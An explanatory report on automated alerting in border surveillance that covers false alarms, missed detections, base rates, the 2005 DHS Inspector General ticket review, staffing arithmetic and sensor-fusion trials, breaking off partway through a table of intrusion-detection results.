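# Human Oversight of Automated Alerts in Border Surveillance: False Alarms, Missed Detections and What Operators Can Check

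## How a surveillance alert reaches an operator, and what counts as a miss

Border surveillance systems monitor the land and water between official crossing points with radar, daylight and thermal cameras, and sensors buried in the ground. The data goes to a control room, where a person decides whether to send anyone out. For decades, staff watched the screens themselves and looked into as many sensor activations as they had time for. In newer systems, software first discards whatever it classes as harmless, such as a cow, and turns the rest into alerts, which are messages to an operator that something may need attention.

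The United States has a little over 800 surveillance towers along its borders and plans for about 2,300 by 2034, according to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), a yearly review by the audit office of the US Congress. Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) intends to add AI upgrades to 148 existing camera towers in 2026.

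Filtering makes the operator's workload manageable but limits what the operator can check. An operator can open an alert, look at the picture and see that a cow caused a false alarm. If the software discards a detection of a real person, the operator receives no alert to review.

### One event, from sensor to record

In a statement summarized by Construction Dive, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that includes the Border Patrol, described how its autonomous towers alert agents. Radar detects movement, a camera turns toward it, and software analyzes the image for people or vehicles. Border Patrol agents then receive an alert and make the final decision about what was detected and whether it poses a threat. *Testimony of Eric Hysen* (Hysen, 2023), given to Congress by DHS's chief information officer, describes much the same process, in which computer vision picks out potential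 threats and agents decide what to do about them.

The fullest description of what happens after an alert is in an older report, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), which lists five steps. A sensor alert opens a ticket in a database, a dispatcher radios an agent, the agent acknowledges and investigates, the agent reports back, and the dispatcher enters the result. The equipment has changed considerably since then, but any system that sends a person to investigate needs similar steps.

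Things can go wrong all along this chain, and the chance that anybody notices varies a lot from step to step.

The sensor may register nothing. If it has stopped working, someone can find out. Ground sensors in use in 2005, for example, sent periodic test signals, and when these stopped, the battery was usually flat. There is no similar sign when a working sensor fails to register a person.

The software can also misclassify what the sensor registers. If it labels an animal as a person, the operator sees the animal and closes the alert. But when a person is labeled as an animal, the footage may still exist among the unalerted data (recordings for which the system raised no alert), and nobody has a particular reason to open it.

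The system then raises an alert if the evidence reaches a threshold, which somebody has to choose. In *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, a study of construction-site monitoring, Zhou and Liao (2022) observe that most alarm systems use a low threshold because a miss is typically far more serious than a false alarm. As a result, most alerts turn out to be false. When a person's score falls just below the threshold, the console shows the operator the same thing as when nobody is there.

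Operators have to verify each alert, and they sometimes close real ones by mistake. When that happens, a supervisor can at least review the image and the decision. Verification also requires someone on duty. CBP relies on specialists to watch the video from its camera towers, and GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) reports that the agency has had trouble staffing that job along the northern border.

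Dispatch can fail even when everyone has judged the alert correctly. In the 2005 account, a dispatcher might be unable to use the radio because an arrest was in progress elsewhere, or no agent might be free. After a long delay, staff might clear the ticket as "Unidentified," "Not Available" or "Unknown." Such an alert is hard to score as correct or false because nobody learned whether a person was there.

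At the end of the process, Border Patrol agents log "asset assists," cases in which a technology contributed to an apprehension or a seizure. Because the log covers only successes, it leaves out people whom nobody detected. It was not very accurate about the successes either. GAO's *Southwest Border Security* (2017) found that stations in the Rio Grande Valley had credited nearly 500 assists in 2016 to a type of tower that the sector did not have.

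### Four outcomes and four rates

Each event has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the system raises an alert and whether a relevant person or vehicle is present. An alert is correct if one is present and a false alarm if not. If the system raises no alert, the outcome is a miss when a relevant person or vehicle is present and a correct silence otherwise. The table uses invented round numbers for 100,000 events that the sensors register.

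| | Relevant person or vehicle present | Nothing relevant present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 95 correct alerts | 999 false alarms | 1,094 |
| **No alert** | 5 misses | 98,901 correct silences | 98,906 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Four rates come out of these counts:

- The detection rate is the share of relevant people or vehicles for which the system raises an alert: 95 of 100, or 95 percent.
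- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events for which it raises an alert: 999 of 99,900, or 1 percent.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real: 95 of 1,094, or a little under 9 percent.
- The base rate is how common relevant events are among everything the sensors register: 100 of 100,000, or 0.1 percent.

The table understates the system's misses because it counts only events that a sensor registered. A person whom no sensor picked up is also a miss, but does not appear in the table.

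These definitions depend on what counts as "relevant". If software labels a rancher checking a fence as a person, the classification is correct, but the alert is still a false alarm because nobody needed to respond. The Inspector General's list of ticket results had entries for "Legitimate Traffic" and "Local Traffic" for this sort of case. Better image recognition helps reduce false alarms caused by cows, but does little about those caused by ranchers.

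It surprises many people that a sensor with a 95 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false alarm rate can be wrong eleven times out of twelve when it raises an alert. The mistake behind the surprise, the base-rate fallacy, is to read "1 percent false alarm rate" as "1 percent of alerts are false." With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate,

precision = *d·b* / (*d·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*)).

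When *b* is tiny, harmless events are so much more common than relevant ones that false alarms outnumber real alerts even if only a small fraction of harmless events trigger an alert. Improving detection barely raises precision, which reaches only 9 percent in the example even with a perfect detection rate. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its value raises precision to about 49 percent. If 10 relevant people cross instead of 100, with the same equipment and harmless traffic, precision falls below 1 percent.

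The same arithmetic applies wherever people screen for something rare. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) describes a system that flags anyone who matches at least 15 of 1,000 attributes, where an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each one. An innocent person matches five on average and has a 0.0226 percent chance of matching 15 or more, so a city of a million innocent people would produce about 226 false alerts. If the city also held ten real targets and the system flagged all of them, about 4 percent of its alerts would be correct.

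Cybersecurity has the same problem on a large scale. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite measurements from one security operations center where 0.01 percent of alerts corresponded to true attacks. Analysts still have to examine the rest. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) estimates that this work would take more than 37,000 analysts per shift at typical false alarm rates and 2011 volumes of network traffic. No border agency will hire that many people, so there is pressure to filter alerts more heavily.

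### Why misses stay out of sight

Go back to the table and suppose the people running the system have had enough of 999 false alarms. They raise the threshold. The false alarm rate drops to 0.1 percent, and the detection rate drops with it, to 80 percent. (Sensor fusion, which combines the evidence of several sensors into one judgment, is a way of trying to get a better bargain than this.)

The operator now receives about 180 alerts instead of 1,094, and 80 of them are real. Precision is much higher, but misses have risen from 5 to 20. The system looks far better from the console because the screen doesn't show the increase in misses.

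Reviewers can count false alarms because each one leaves a record, such as an image or a ticket, even if some tickets close without an answer, but a miss leaves nothing to review. An agency with decent records can therefore estimate precision. To estimate the detection rate, it would also need to know how many people were actually there, which isn't in those records. Border Patrol officials told the DHS Office of Inspector General in 2005 that to measure what the technology contributed, they would need to know how many illegal entries people attempted and how many succeeded, and that this information was not easy to get.

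Agencies also learn of misses in other ways, such as when a resident phones in, an agent finds footprints, or someone finds a body. An agency can also look for misses by reviewing a sample of the data that produced no alert, or by running a seeded test, in which it places a known target in the system's path and checks whether an alert follows. The US tower program has a formal performance requirement for detection, which GAO lists as met for the older towers. That result is useful, but it is better evidence of how the towers perform under test conditions than of how they perform on any given night.

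### Misses, operator errors and trust

People often say "missed detection" for two different failures. In January 2024 CBP briefed contractors on the gaps in its technology, and The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* reports that one of the main ones was too many missed crossings, which the agency put down to agents spending long shifts in front of computers. Most of these sound like operator errors: the image reached a person, who ignored it, misread it or closed it wrongly. A miss by the system is a case in which no alert ever went out. (Both can happen at once, if the software stays silent while the raw video plays on a screen that nobody is watching closely.)

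Operator errors and software misses need different fixes. Shorter shifts and more staff reduce operator errors but don't help detect a person the software has filtered out. CBP preferred more automation, to the point where operators would check the system only occasionally. That could well reduce operator errors, but it would also make an operator less likely to happen to see a crossing on the video when the software fails to flag it.

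How much an operator checks depends on trust, and researchers separate two behaviors. Compliance means acting on an alert when one is given. Reliance, as *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines it, is the tendency to accept the lack of an alarm as a sign that nothing is there. Both can be observed, so researchers can measure them without guessing at anyone's state of mind. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* uses the term "spillover" for a person taking a necessary action although no warning came. An example is an operator spotting someone while scanning a feed that has raised no alert, which is about the only way an operator catches a miss as it happens.

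Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is, separately for its alerts and for its silence. Operators get plenty of feedback on alerts but almost none on silence, and the little they get is misleading. In the original table, silence is correct 99.995 percent of the time. Because relevant events are so rare, silence would still be correct 99.9 percent of the time if the system were unplugged. An operator could therefore work for months with a system that detects nothing and find its silence correct on nearly every occasion.

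Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or the lack of one, despite other available evidence to the contrary. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a related problem, complacency, as monitoring an automated system less than one should, which results in failures. The paper also notes that complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable. This is a problem for border surveillance because operators have less reason to look beyond the console as its alerts become fewer and more precise.

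### What each error costs, and to whom

When a surveillance system misses someone, the border agency fails to see an entry, and the person crossing may lose a chance of rescue. The Border Patrol's El Paso sector said in a statement carried by HSToday that accurate detection by its autonomous towers "can and will save migrant lives," and an analyst at the Migration Policy Institute told The Markup that remote towers have helped with search and rescue. The border researcher Samuel Chambers disputes that surveillance makes crossing safer overall. According to his research, which The Markup also reports, more surveillance makes crossings take more time, energy and water, and so makes them more dangerous. Both claims can be true. A tower may save someone within its range and also be part of the reason someone else took a harder route, so a higher detection rate doesn't necessarily make crossing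 safer.

False alarms take up agents' time, and an agent checking an alert set off by a cow cannot respond to a real one that arrives ten minutes later. Zhou and Liao point out that after enough false alarms, people start to respond late or stop responding, even to true alerts.

Alerts can also harm residents. Someone who lives near the border can set off an alert by going out after dark, and an agent may stop them without cause. Some of the harm does not depend on errors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the towers watch towns, school playgrounds, backyards and vehicles. A camera records a backyard whether or not an alert follows. GAO found that DHS law enforcement agencies may ask the department's civil rights office for advice about bias in whom the technology singles out, but are not required to.

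People affected by false alarms and people affected by misses do not have equal say over the threshold. Agents and operators deal with false alarms on every shift and can ask for fewer. A person the system missed is in no position to complain, and usually no one else knows about the miss. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran documented a possible result of this imbalance in cybersecurity, where analysts add exclusions to detection rules to reduce false alarms and rarely remove them, even though each exclusion was sensible when added. Border software will not necessarily accumulate exclusions in the same way, but the people tuning it face much the same incentive.

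## The US border sensor network in 2005: more alerts than staff could check

Filtering hides missed detections, but without it staff can receive more alerts than they can check. In 2005 the Border Patrol's Integrated Surveillance Intelligence System (ISIS) sent staff nearly everything its sensors registered. It consisted of more than 11,000 ground sensors, 255 camera sites and a database that logged each alert as a ticket, and it had cost more than $429 million since 1997. The DHS Office of Inspector General sampled the tickets that spring and found that staff on the Mexican border never learned what had caused most of their sensor alerts.

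Staff could do a little filtering by adjusting a sensor's sensitivity or discounting a burst of alerts that coincided with an earthquake, blasting or a storm. Otherwise, somebody had to investigate nearly every activation, because the sensors registered a passing train and a person crossing illegally in much the same way.

### One dispatcher, five steps

Opening the ticket was the only automatic step of the five between a sensor alert and a recorded result. The radio call, the investigation, the report back and the final entry all took staff time. If the initial report came from a camera or a resident, the dispatcher also had to open the ticket.

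Dispatchers were also supposed to check the cameras before sending anyone. In 1999 the head of the immigration service told Congress that when a sensor went off, a camera would turn toward it automatically. The Border Patrol tested this, but the cameras did not turn reliably, and the system could not handle several sensors near one camera going off in quick succession. The agency never deployed it. If there was a camera nearby, dispatchers had to select it, steer it with a keyboard and try to work out what had set off the sensor.

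At one location, the Inspector General found a single dispatcher handling the radio, processing sensor alerts and monitoring 32 cameras. The sector had three keyboards, so staff could steer only a few cameras at a time. The cameras could not detect movement themselves, so a crossing shown on a screen would go unnoticed unless someone happened to be looking. Given the dispatcher's workload, it seems harsh to call such a miss an operator error.

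### What happened to 29,710 alerts

The sample covered every ticket from five 24-hour periods in April and May 2005. It took in three sectors on the Mexican border (El Paso, Laredo and Tucson) and three on the Canadian border (Blaine, Grand Forks and Swanton). These are the results for the Mexican border:

| Source of ticket | Tickets | Ended in apprehension | Person seen or traced but not caught | Identified false alarm | Cause never determined |
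|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor alerts | 29,710 | 252 (under 1%) | 3% | 34% | 62% |
| Camera observations | 155 | 89 (57%) | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Residents, agents and other sources | 780 | 382 (49%) | 4% | 40% | 7% |

The numbers count tickets, not people. One ticket might cover a whole group, and one group might set off several sensors.

Staff found a cause for 38 percent of the sensor alerts, or roughly 11,300. Of these:

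- 90 percent came from local traffic, outbound traffic, trains, animals and the like, and an agent had to investigate to find that out.
- 2 percent came from faulty sensors, repair work or weather, which staff could establish without sending anyone.
- 6 percent involved people who turned back, got away or were waiting near the line.
- 2 percent ended in an apprehension.

Precision among the explained alerts was therefore about 8 percent. For all 29,710 alerts, it could have been anywhere from about 4 percent, if none of the unexplained ones were real, to about 66 percent, if all of them were. The Inspector General assumed that the unexplained alerts resembled the explained ones, and judged that a small percentage of them might have been people crossing. If 8 percent of the 18,400 unexplained alerts were real, nearly 1,500 real alerts went unresolved, about six times the number that led to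 an apprehension.

The true share could be lower than 8 percent if dispatchers sent agents to the most promising alerts first. It could also be higher, since agents are most likely to be busy when many people are crossing. The tickets don't show which effect was stronger.

In testimony to a House subcommittee that December, Skinner (2005), the inspector general, said that 2 percent of sensor alerts on the southwest border resulted in apprehensions. That percentage includes only alerts with a known cause; among all alerts, the share was 0.85 percent.

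The camera tickets look far better, with 57 percent ending in an apprehension, but a person had already filtered them, because dispatchers opened a ticket only after seeing something suspicious. This produced about ten camera tickets per sector per day, nearly all of them real. There was no record of what had crossed the screens while the dispatcher was looking elsewhere, so the cameras had high precision and an unknown number of misses, much as a heavily filtered automated system does.

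Sectors also labeled unexplained alerts inconsistently. One southwest sector closed 10,252 sensor tickets as "Unidentified" and three as "Not Available," while another closed 7,503 as "Not Available" and none as "Unidentified." The Border Patrol defined "Not Available" as meaning that someone had investigated but had no result yet. However, the Inspector General found that tickets went unexplained because agents had arrived too late or had never been sent. A manager who relied on the labels would have thought that agents were checking alerts they had never reached.

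Those two sectors also account for about 96 percent of the unexplained alerts in the southwest sample, so the 62 percent average combines sectors with very different rates.

### How many people would it have taken?

The review gives an average of one sensor alert every 44 seconds on the southwest border. This is the rate for a single sector. Three sectors over five days make 15 sector-days, so:

29,710 alerts ÷ 15 sector-days ≈ 1,981 alerts per sector per day ≈ 82.5 per hour

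3,600 seconds ÷ 82.5 ≈ 44 seconds

The three sectors together produced an alert about every 15 seconds. By the same method, the northern sectors each produced 5.8 alerts an hour, or about one every ten minutes.

The average number of staff busy checking alerts is the number of alerts per hour, times the minutes each check takes, divided by 60. The Inspector General did not report how long a check took, so the times below are assumptions.

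| Minutes per alert | People busy at any time, southwest sector | People busy at any time, northern sector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 14 | 1 |
| 30 | 41 | 2.9 |

A dispatcher might need two minutes per alert to find a camera, make the radio call and enter the result. An agent might need 30 minutes to drive out, look around and report back. On these assumptions, an average southwest sector would have needed about three dispatchers and 41 agents on duty at all hours just to answer sensor alerts. Covering one post around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so the sector would have had to employ about 12 dispatchers and 173 agents for this work.

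These figures are probably too high in one respect, because a single truck can set off several sensors and one trip then settles all of the alerts. They are still useful for comparison. One sector in the review had eight dispatchers to staff a 24-hour operation, or fewer than two on duty at a time. They also had to handle the radio and cameras.

The capacity needed can also be estimated without guessing how long a check takes. Staff in the southwest sectors found the cause of 38 percent of 82.5 alerts an hour, or about 31. In the north they found the cause of 93 percent of 5.8, or a little over five. The southwest sectors explained about six times as many alerts per hour as the northern ones, but still left 51 an hour unexplained. That looks much more like a shortage of staff than a lack of effort or skill. To explain every alert at the same rate of work, the southwest sectors would have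 needed about 2.6 times the capacity.

Even that would not have been enough at busy times, because alerts arrive at irregular intervals. *Analyzing the Homeland Security of the U.S.-Mexico Border*, by Wein, Liu and Motskin, models an agent as a server in a queue where nobody waits. If the agent is busy apprehending one person, the next person to arrive gets through. When arrivals in such a queue are random, the share who find the agent busy equals the share of time the agent is busy. Suppose an agent receives one alert every 30 minutes on average and needs 30 minutes to respond to each. Evenly spaced alerts would exactly fill the agent's shift, but with random timing, half of them arrive while the agent is responding to another.

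Real agents have more leeway than those in this model, since some alerts can wait a few minutes and a neighboring agent can sometimes step in. But the agents in the model are busy only with actual crossers. In 2005, agents also spent time checking alerts set off by trains and cattle, and real alerts might have gone unanswered during that time.

Adding sensors would have raised the number of alerts without adding anyone to check them. Hiring agents would have helped only so far, because every call went through a dispatcher. Between September 2001 and March 2005 the Border Patrol gained 1,255 agents, while the number of dispatcher positions fell from 244 to 241. One senior sector official told the Inspector General that he did not need any more agents until he got more dispatchers to support them. (In 2026 GAO found that CBP had no plan to close its shortage of monitoring staff on the northern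 border.)

### Why the agency could not calculate a detection rate

All these findings concern alerts that the system raised. The sample contains very little information about missed detections, even though almost no software processed the sensor signals before they reached staff.

A detection rate needs the total number of people who crossed, and the Border Patrol did not have it. Suppose that each of the roughly 1,000 sensor alerts that staff traced to people crossing stood for one separate group. If 1,250 groups crossed in the sampled sectors on those days, the sensors detected at least 80 percent of them. If 5,000 crossed, the figure could be as low as 20 percent. The tickets would look the same in both cases. (There are ways to estimate the total, but the agency was not using one to test its sensors.)

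The "got away" tickets record only people who escaped after something had drawn attention to them. Someone who set off no sensor and met no agent does not appear in any record.

Residents, agents and other agencies accounted for 382 tickets that ended in an apprehension, compared with 252 for the sensors. Some of those 382 must have involved people whom no sensor had registered, either because there was no sensor nearby or because a working one did not trigger. Matching each apprehension to the nearest sensor could have exposed some of the missed detections. But none of the sector officials interviewed said they were analyzing even the accuracy of the alerts. Intelligence staff used the sensor data to study traffic patterns and decide where to put agents and more sensors.

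Border Patrol officials reasonably objected to judging the system by apprehensions, because if cameras deter people from crossing, a good system should reduce apprehensions. But a system that misses more people also reduces them, and without a count of crossings, a fall could have either cause. The officials nonetheless described ISIS as a "force-multiplier" that freed agents from watching the border and spared them from responding to false alarms. They could not produce figures to support this, and 90 percent of the explained alerts had sent agents out to look at trains, traffic and animals, which is evidence against the claim about false alarms.

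The Inspector General recommended that CBP develop measures of whether the technology was working. CBP replied that it already used such measures, through a tracking system that nobody had mentioned during the field visits or at headquarters. The Inspector General left the recommendation open.

### What later audits found

GAO's *Border Security* (2006) describes how DHS stopped work on the planned successor to ISIS and moved the effort into a broader program. That program included SBInet, a network of towers that addressed the main technical weakness of 2005 by combining radar with cameras. The Los Angeles Times' *Border system needs work, Chertoff says* reports that SBInet did not satisfy DHS in its initial tests. CBP eventually deployed it along 53 miles of the Arizona border at a cost of about $1 billion, and DHS canceled further purchases in January 2011 because of its performance, cost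 and delays.

A later review for CBP was more favorable to the towers already in place. It concluded that they had improved agents' safety and awareness of their surroundings, but neither benefit measures the towers' detection rate. For the next generation of towers, CBP planned a 30-day user test at a single station. According to GAO's *Arizona Border Surveillance Technology Plan* (2014), the DHS director of testing warned that results from one site on a clear, warm day would not represent performance in other weather or terrain.

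The same audit examined the log of asset assists, where agents could record that technology had helped with an apprehension. In the Tucson sector, agents had recorded no assist for 115,517 of 166,976 apprehension events (69 percent) between fiscal year 2010 and June 2013. Recording one was optional, so a blank could mean that no technology had helped or that the agent had skipped the field. This made it harder to count successes and to find missed detections. About 43 percent of the apprehension events took place within range of a tower. If a radar tower had raised no alert for some of these people, GAO could not have distinguished those misses from the other blanks.

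Border Patrol made the field mandatory in June 2014, which increased the number of entries but did not necessarily improve their quality. During the audit it published in 2017, GAO told headquarters that the Rio Grande Valley sector was crediting assists to towers it did not have. Headquarters said in December 2016 that it would raise the matter with the sector, but data through early May 2017 showed agents there still making such entries. Officials suggested that some agents might be filling in the field as fast as possible to get on with other duties. They also said the agency used the data only to answer outside requests, not for planning, budgeting or measuring performance.

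By then Border Patrol had produced one case study of what its technology contributed, limited to a single location and a few types of equipment. It was also introducing a system to link agents' actions, such as spotting someone on camera, to results such as apprehensions. GAO considered this progress but found that the agency was not yet using the system to analyze performance.

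## Combining sensors to cut false alarms: a forest-border system and a vendor trial

In 2005, Border Patrol dispatchers had to combine evidence from ground sensors and cameras by hand. Sensor fusion uses software to do this, much as the newer US towers do, and can remove most false alarms. Its effect on missed detections depends on how the software combines the evidence, and an operator cannot determine that effect from the number of alerts.

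Border surveillance is difficult in forests because wind and rain move branches, which set off sensors, and trees hide people from cameras. In *Fusion of Heterogenous Sensor Data in Border Surveillance*, Patino, Hubner and colleagues (2022) tested a fusion system on recordings from FOLDOUT, an EU research project on detecting people through foliage. The project aims to make border guards' work simpler and faster, according to *Through-foliage detection, including in the outermost regions of the EU*, a progress report on CORDIS, the EU's research database. The project's CORDIS page also mentions search and rescue, and a two-year pilot in Bulgaria.

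### How the forest system decides

The system used a thermal camera, an ordinary color camera and six passive infrared detectors, which respond to changes in heat like a household burglar alarm. It turned their signals into alerts in five steps.

1. Each sensor reports detections. For the cameras, an image recognition program called YOLOv5 looks for people in every frame and gives each detection a confidence score. An infrared detector reports only that something warm moved, so the software assigns it a fixed score.
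2. The software places each detection on a shared map. An infrared detection becomes a circle around the sensor, and a camera detection becomes a patch of ground in the direction the camera was facing. A small error in the recorded height or angle of a camera shifts the patch, in the worst case by a few tens of meters, and two sensors that have both detected the same person may then appear to disagree.
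3. The map is a grid of cells, with a separate copy for each type of sensor. A new detection raises a cell's score, and old evidence fades: new score = min(1, old score × *e*^(−*λt*) + *w*). Here *t* is the time since the last update, *λ* sets how fast evidence fades, and *w* is the weight of the new detection. In the paper's example, a thermal detection has a weight of 1/30, so it takes at least 30 of them in quick succession to fill a cell. A bush that looks like a person for one frame makes little difference.
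4. The software averages the maps and raises an alert wherever the average exceeds 0.8. With two types of sensor, the condition is ½·*D*₁ + ½·*D*₂ > 0.8, where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the two scores for a cell.
5. A tracker joins successive detections into a path. It calculates a cost that grows with the distance and the time between a new detection and the end of an existing track. If the cost is low enough, the detection joins the track, and otherwise it starts a new one.

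The averaging step mainly affects missed detections. With two types of sensor, a full score from one contributes 0.5, which is too low to raise an alert. Even if the thermal camera gives its maximum score, the infrared detectors still need a score above 0.6. With three types, each counts for a third, and two full scores reach only 0.67, so all three have to contribute. A sensor that reports nothing therefore counts as evidence that nobody is there, even if a tree is blocking its view. Patino and colleagues write that the system can also raise alarms where different types of sensor do not overlap, if confidence is high enough, but this is hard to reconcile with these weights.

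### What agreement costs

An example with invented numbers shows how a rule like this affects misses. Suppose 50 people and 10,000 harmless events pass two sensors every day. Each sensor has a detection rate *d* of 90 percent and a false alarm rate *f* of 10 percent, and their errors are independent, meaning that an error in one sensor does not change the chance of an error in the other.

- With one sensor, there are 50·*d* = 45 real alerts and 10,000·*f* = 1,000 false alarms.
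- If both sensors have to agree, there are 50·*d*² = 40.5 real alerts and 10,000·*f*² = 100 false alarms.
- If either sensor is enough, there are 50·(1 − (1 − *d*)²) = 49.5 real alerts and 10,000·(1 − (1 − *f*)²) = 1,900 false alarms.

Requiring both sensors to agree cuts the operator's alerts from 1,045 to about 141. It also nearly doubles the misses, from 5 to 9.5, because the system now misses a person if either sensor does. Alerting when either sensor detects something almost eliminates misses but raises the number of alerts to about 1,950.

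Both rules discard information because they reduce each sensor's evidence to a yes or a no. Suppose instead that each sensor produces a numerical reading. For harmless events, the readings follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For people, they follow a normal curve with the same standard deviation but a higher mean. With a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the threshold is 1.28 and the mean for people is 2.56.

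Under this equal-variance normal model, the best possible rule is to add the two readings and compare the sum with a threshold. Adding them doubles the distance between the two means but widens the curves only by a factor of √2, so the separation grows from 2.563 to 2.563 × √2 = 3.625 standard deviations. Now set the threshold so that 1 percent of harmless events get through, as they do when both sensors have to agree. That puts it 2.326 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and

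detection rate = Φ(3.625 − 2.326) = Φ(1.299) ≈ 90.3 percent,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below *x*. The operator receives about 145 alerts, and the system misses about 5 people.

The improvement comes from letting a strong reading on one sensor make up for a weak reading on the other. If the sensors give readings of 1.2 and 2.5 for the same person, the agreement rule rejects them because 1.2 is just under 1.28. Their sum, 3.7, is above the threshold for the sum, which is 3.29.

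*Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) describes a small experiment with much the same pattern. An infrared motion sensor alone detected every intrusion but produced 39 false triggers in 40 events. Adding an ultrasonic distance sensor removed the false triggers with either method of combining the two. The system detected 85 percent of intrusions when both sensors had to pass a fixed threshold, and 95 percent when it combined their confidence scores. Forty events are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several percent.

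There is a cheaper way to get down to 145 alerts, which is to keep one sensor and raise its threshold:

| Rule | Alerts per day | Real alerts | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,045 | 45 | 5 | 4% |
| Either sensor is enough | 1,950 | 49.5 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Both sensors must agree | 141 | 40.5 | 9.5 | 29% |
| Weigh both sensors' evidence | 145 | 45 | 5 | 31% |
| One sensor, stricter threshold | 145 | 31 | 19 | 21% |

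Combining evidence from two sensors improves discrimination, the system's ability to tell people from harmless events. A stricter threshold only raises the amount of evidence needed for an alert, without improving discrimination. Either change cuts the operator's alerts from 1,045 a day to 145, but combining the sensors leaves 5 misses, while the stricter threshold leaves 19.

Checking which alerts were real does not settle the matter, because 31 real alerts could mean 31 of 50 people or 31 of 34.

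When a system gets better at telling targets from noise, someone also has to choose whether to use the improvement to reduce false alarms or missed detections. In the radar simulations in *A Block-Sparse Bayesian Learning Algorithm with Dictionary Parameter Estimation* (2025), adding radars reduced false alarms, but an engineer could instead lower the threshold to detect weaker signals. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), a survey of methods for combining sensor decisions, favors weighting false alarms and missed detections by their consequences when those consequences differ.

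### What the forest test found

The test data come from two days in November 2019, when actors followed 15 scripts at a simulated border, alone or in groups, for about 44 minutes in total. Each actor carried a phone that logged its position, so the researchers, unlike the Border Patrol in 2005, knew when somebody was there to detect.

Patino and colleagues divided the recordings into one-second intervals and checked each one for a person and for a detection, so the counts below are numbers of seconds, not people.

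| Sensors | Person detected | Person missed | False detection | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared detectors | 60 | 295 | 54 | 17% | 53% |
| Thermal camera | 270 | 85 | 1,056 | 76% | 20% |
| Thermal and infrared | 175 | 180 | 267 | 49% | 40% |
| Thermal and color | 150 | 205 | 174 | 42% | 46% |
| All three types | 122 | 233 | 98 | 34% | 55% |

(The table leaves out the color camera alone. Its published counts add up to about 4,400 seconds, while those for the other rows add up to about 2,700.)

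Patino and colleagues report that the full system made 91 percent fewer false detections than the thermal camera, but missed people in 233 of 355 seconds, compared with 85 for the camera. They attribute the low detection rate mainly to the infrared detectors, which registered people in only 17 percent of seconds. The tracker may account for some of the other misses. When the researchers gave it the actors' true positions, it worked perfectly in 12 scripts, but in the other three, which all involved groups, it lost people in 9 to 29 percent of the seconds when they were present. The researchers estimate that better tracking might raise the full system's detection rate to 41 percent.

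They nonetheless call the three-way combination the best, because it had the highest accuracy (the share of all seconds that the system classified correctly) and nearly the highest precision. Accuracy rose from 58 percent with the thermal camera to 88 percent with all three sensor types. But somebody was in the zone only 13 percent of the time, so a system that never raised an alert would have scored 87 percent.

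The full system seems to have produced fewer false detections than the thermal camera both because it discriminated better and because it used a stricter threshold. Under the normal model from the two-sensor example, raising the camera's threshold until it produced as few false detections as the full system would have left it finding people in about 19 percent of seconds. The full system found them in 34 percent, so combining sensors did help it tell people from foliage. But its threshold was also much stricter than the camera's original one, which explains why it missed more people. This is a rough estimate, since real sensor readings may not follow normal curves.

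The detection rate per second probably understates how many crossings an operator would be alerted to, because someone might take 20 seconds to cross and one alert in that time could be enough. The study gives no detection rate per crossing, but its breakdown by group size raises doubts about how well the system detects people on their own. In the three scripts with a single actor, that person was in the zone for 39 seconds in total. The thermal camera detected the actor in 22 of those seconds and the full system in 3. During one of the three crossings, the full system detected nobody while the actor was in the zone. Three scripts are a very small sample, but a rescue team looking for one lost person would want to know about these results before treating the absence of an alert as a sign that nobody is there.

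### Fusion that reduced both errors

Combining sensors doesn't have to increase missed detections. Two of the researchers behind the forest system later worked on one for railways. *Robust Detection of Critical Events in the Context of Railway Security* (Hubner, Wohlleben and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of that system with actors at a depot in Austria. Instead of averaging the sensors' outputs, the software gives each cell of the map a probability *p* that something is there, starting at 0.5 for "unknown," and adds up the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), from all the sensors. The log-odds of 0.5 are zero, so a sensor that reports nothing leaves the total unchanged rather than lowering it as averaging did, and one sufficiently confident sensor can raise an alert.

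For trespassing, the thermal camera alone had a detection rate of 78 percent, and 16.5 percent of its detections were false. Combining it with microphones raised the detection rate to 88 percent and cut the false share to 9.7 percent. Accumulating the thermal camera's own evidence over time cut the false share to 9.6 percent without microphones, so the microphones' contribution was additional detections. Adding radar as well raised the false share to 27 percent. Radar cannot distinguish a person's movement from a rabbit's, and the software could not detect when a high-confidence report was wrong.

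Hubner and colleagues accept that these results fall short of what a real operator would expect. They note that with 500 cameras each processing one frame per second, a false positive rate of 0.2 percent produces a false alarm every second.

A more recent study, *Limited-Data Radar–Audio Fusion for Room-Level Intrusion Detection* (Vladu, Rostas and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of fusion from the effect of a stricter alarm rule. The researchers combined a small radar with microphones to detect intruders in a room of about 5 by 5 meters. They also exposed the system to falling objects, storm noise, sirens and voices. The test covered 1,244 short time windows, about half of which contained an intrusion.

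| System | Windows with a missed intrusion | Windows with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 147 | 32 |
| Microphones alone | 201 | 25 |
| Radar and microphones | 95 | 26 |
| Radar and microphones, with smoothing | 113 | 16 |

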